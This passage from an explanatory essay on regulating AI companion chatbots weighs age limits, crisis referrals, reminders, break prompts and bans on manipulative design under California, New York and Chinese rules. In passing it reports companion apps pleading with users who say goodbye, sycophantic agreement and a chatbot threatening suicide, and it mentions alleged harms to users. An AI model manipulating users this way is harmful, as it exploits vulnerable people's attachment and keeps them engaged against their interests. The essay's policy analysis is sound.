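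An age limit is the most direct remedy for sexual talk with minors, provided the company can tell who is a minor. California's extra protections apply only to users the company knows are under 18, so a 14-year-old who gives a false birthday may not get them. Stricter checks would identify more children, but adults would have to prove their age to a company that already holds their private conversations.

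Age limits don't protect adults. Only one of the seven people in the November 2025 lawsuits was a minor, and Soelberg was 56. Litigants aren't a representative sample, but these cases show that the alleged harms aren't confined to teenagers.

After Character.AI announced the limit, young users wrote on forums about losing "the only 'person' who listens", according to Psychiatric Times. They had 27 days' notice, more than Soulmate's users got. A teenager with no one else to talk to may be safer without the chatbot, but only if somebody notices that the teenager has lost it.

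### Crisis referrals, reminders and breaks

A crisis referral addresses the most serious harm and costs the company almost nothing. But if OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, more than 100 suggestions to seek help did not save Raine. The chatbot may also need to change how it responds in the rest of the conversation. California's requirement to prevent harmful content therefore matters more than the helpline number, but it is much harder to meet because a model can give a harmful reply after six safe ones.

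From July 2027, companies will have to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous year. The total could show how often users mention suicide, but it would be a bad measure of success because 100 referrals ignored by one teenager would count the same as 100 referrals that each led a different person to call a helpline.

The reminders are meant to correct the belief that the chatbot is human, but few users believe that, and nobody has tested whether reminders reduce attachment. The three-hour interval is also long. Character.AI users average just over an hour a day, according to figures cited in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, so most would not reach it on a typical day. Yurina Noguchi, at her peak of more than ten hours a day, would have seen about three reminders, but she already knew Klaus was an AI.

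Break prompts at least address losing track of time, a problem that long-term users describe. Chi Cheng, who sometimes forgets to eat while talking to Xavier, might find them useful. But a prompt that is easy to dismiss probably won't help a user who has already tried to stop and failed.

### Limits on manipulative design

An early version of California's SB 243 would have banned companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that also keeps gamblers playing. Legislators removed the ban before the bill passed. Without such a rule, neither California's law nor New York's directly forbids a companion from pleading with a user who is saying goodnight.

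China's draft forbids it, and a regulator could enforce such a ban fairly easily by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of how apps respond when users say goodbye. Sycophancy is harder to regulate because agreement is often appropriate. An inspector can recognise when a chatbot threatens suicide, but can't easily tell whether it should have agreed that a user's boss was unfair.

### What the rules leave out

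Long-term users have described several harms that these American laws barely address, above all the sudden loss of a partner. Neither New York nor California requires a company to give notice before it closes a companion or changes its personality. China's draft calls for advance notice when a company withdraws a feature. But the Chinese rules, which were meant to protect users from dependence, also led Doubao and Qwen to close their companions, causing the loss that dependent users fear most.

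The laws also barely address users gradually losing interest in their friends. No single reply causes this, so a company can pass every test of its chatbot's messages while some users slowly stop calling people. Spending is another gap in these laws, although general consumer law may cover the worst cases.

### Could restrictions drive adults away from help?

Restrictions can make life harder for adults who find a companion helpful. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, four months into a relationship, said she had "trembled lest I lose him to the edicts of the platform". People with that fear may hide what they tell the companion, or move to programs such as SillyTavern and KoboldAI, which enthusiasts use for less restricted role-play. If they run the model on their own computer, no company can send them a crisis message.

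Stigma could have a similar effect. A woman who expects a therapist to laugh at her relationship won't mention it, so the therapist can't ask whether the relationship is keeping her at home. Many users already hide their companions from friends.

Nobody has measured how often either of these things happens. The objection is strongest against bans on romantic companions for adults. It has little force against a rule that a companion must let people leave, since users can go to bed when they want to without giving up the relationship. Crisis protocols are harder to judge. If mentioning suicide brings in a stranger and a call to a relative, as China's draft proposed, that could save someone who is about to act, but it could also teach others to hide such thoughts.
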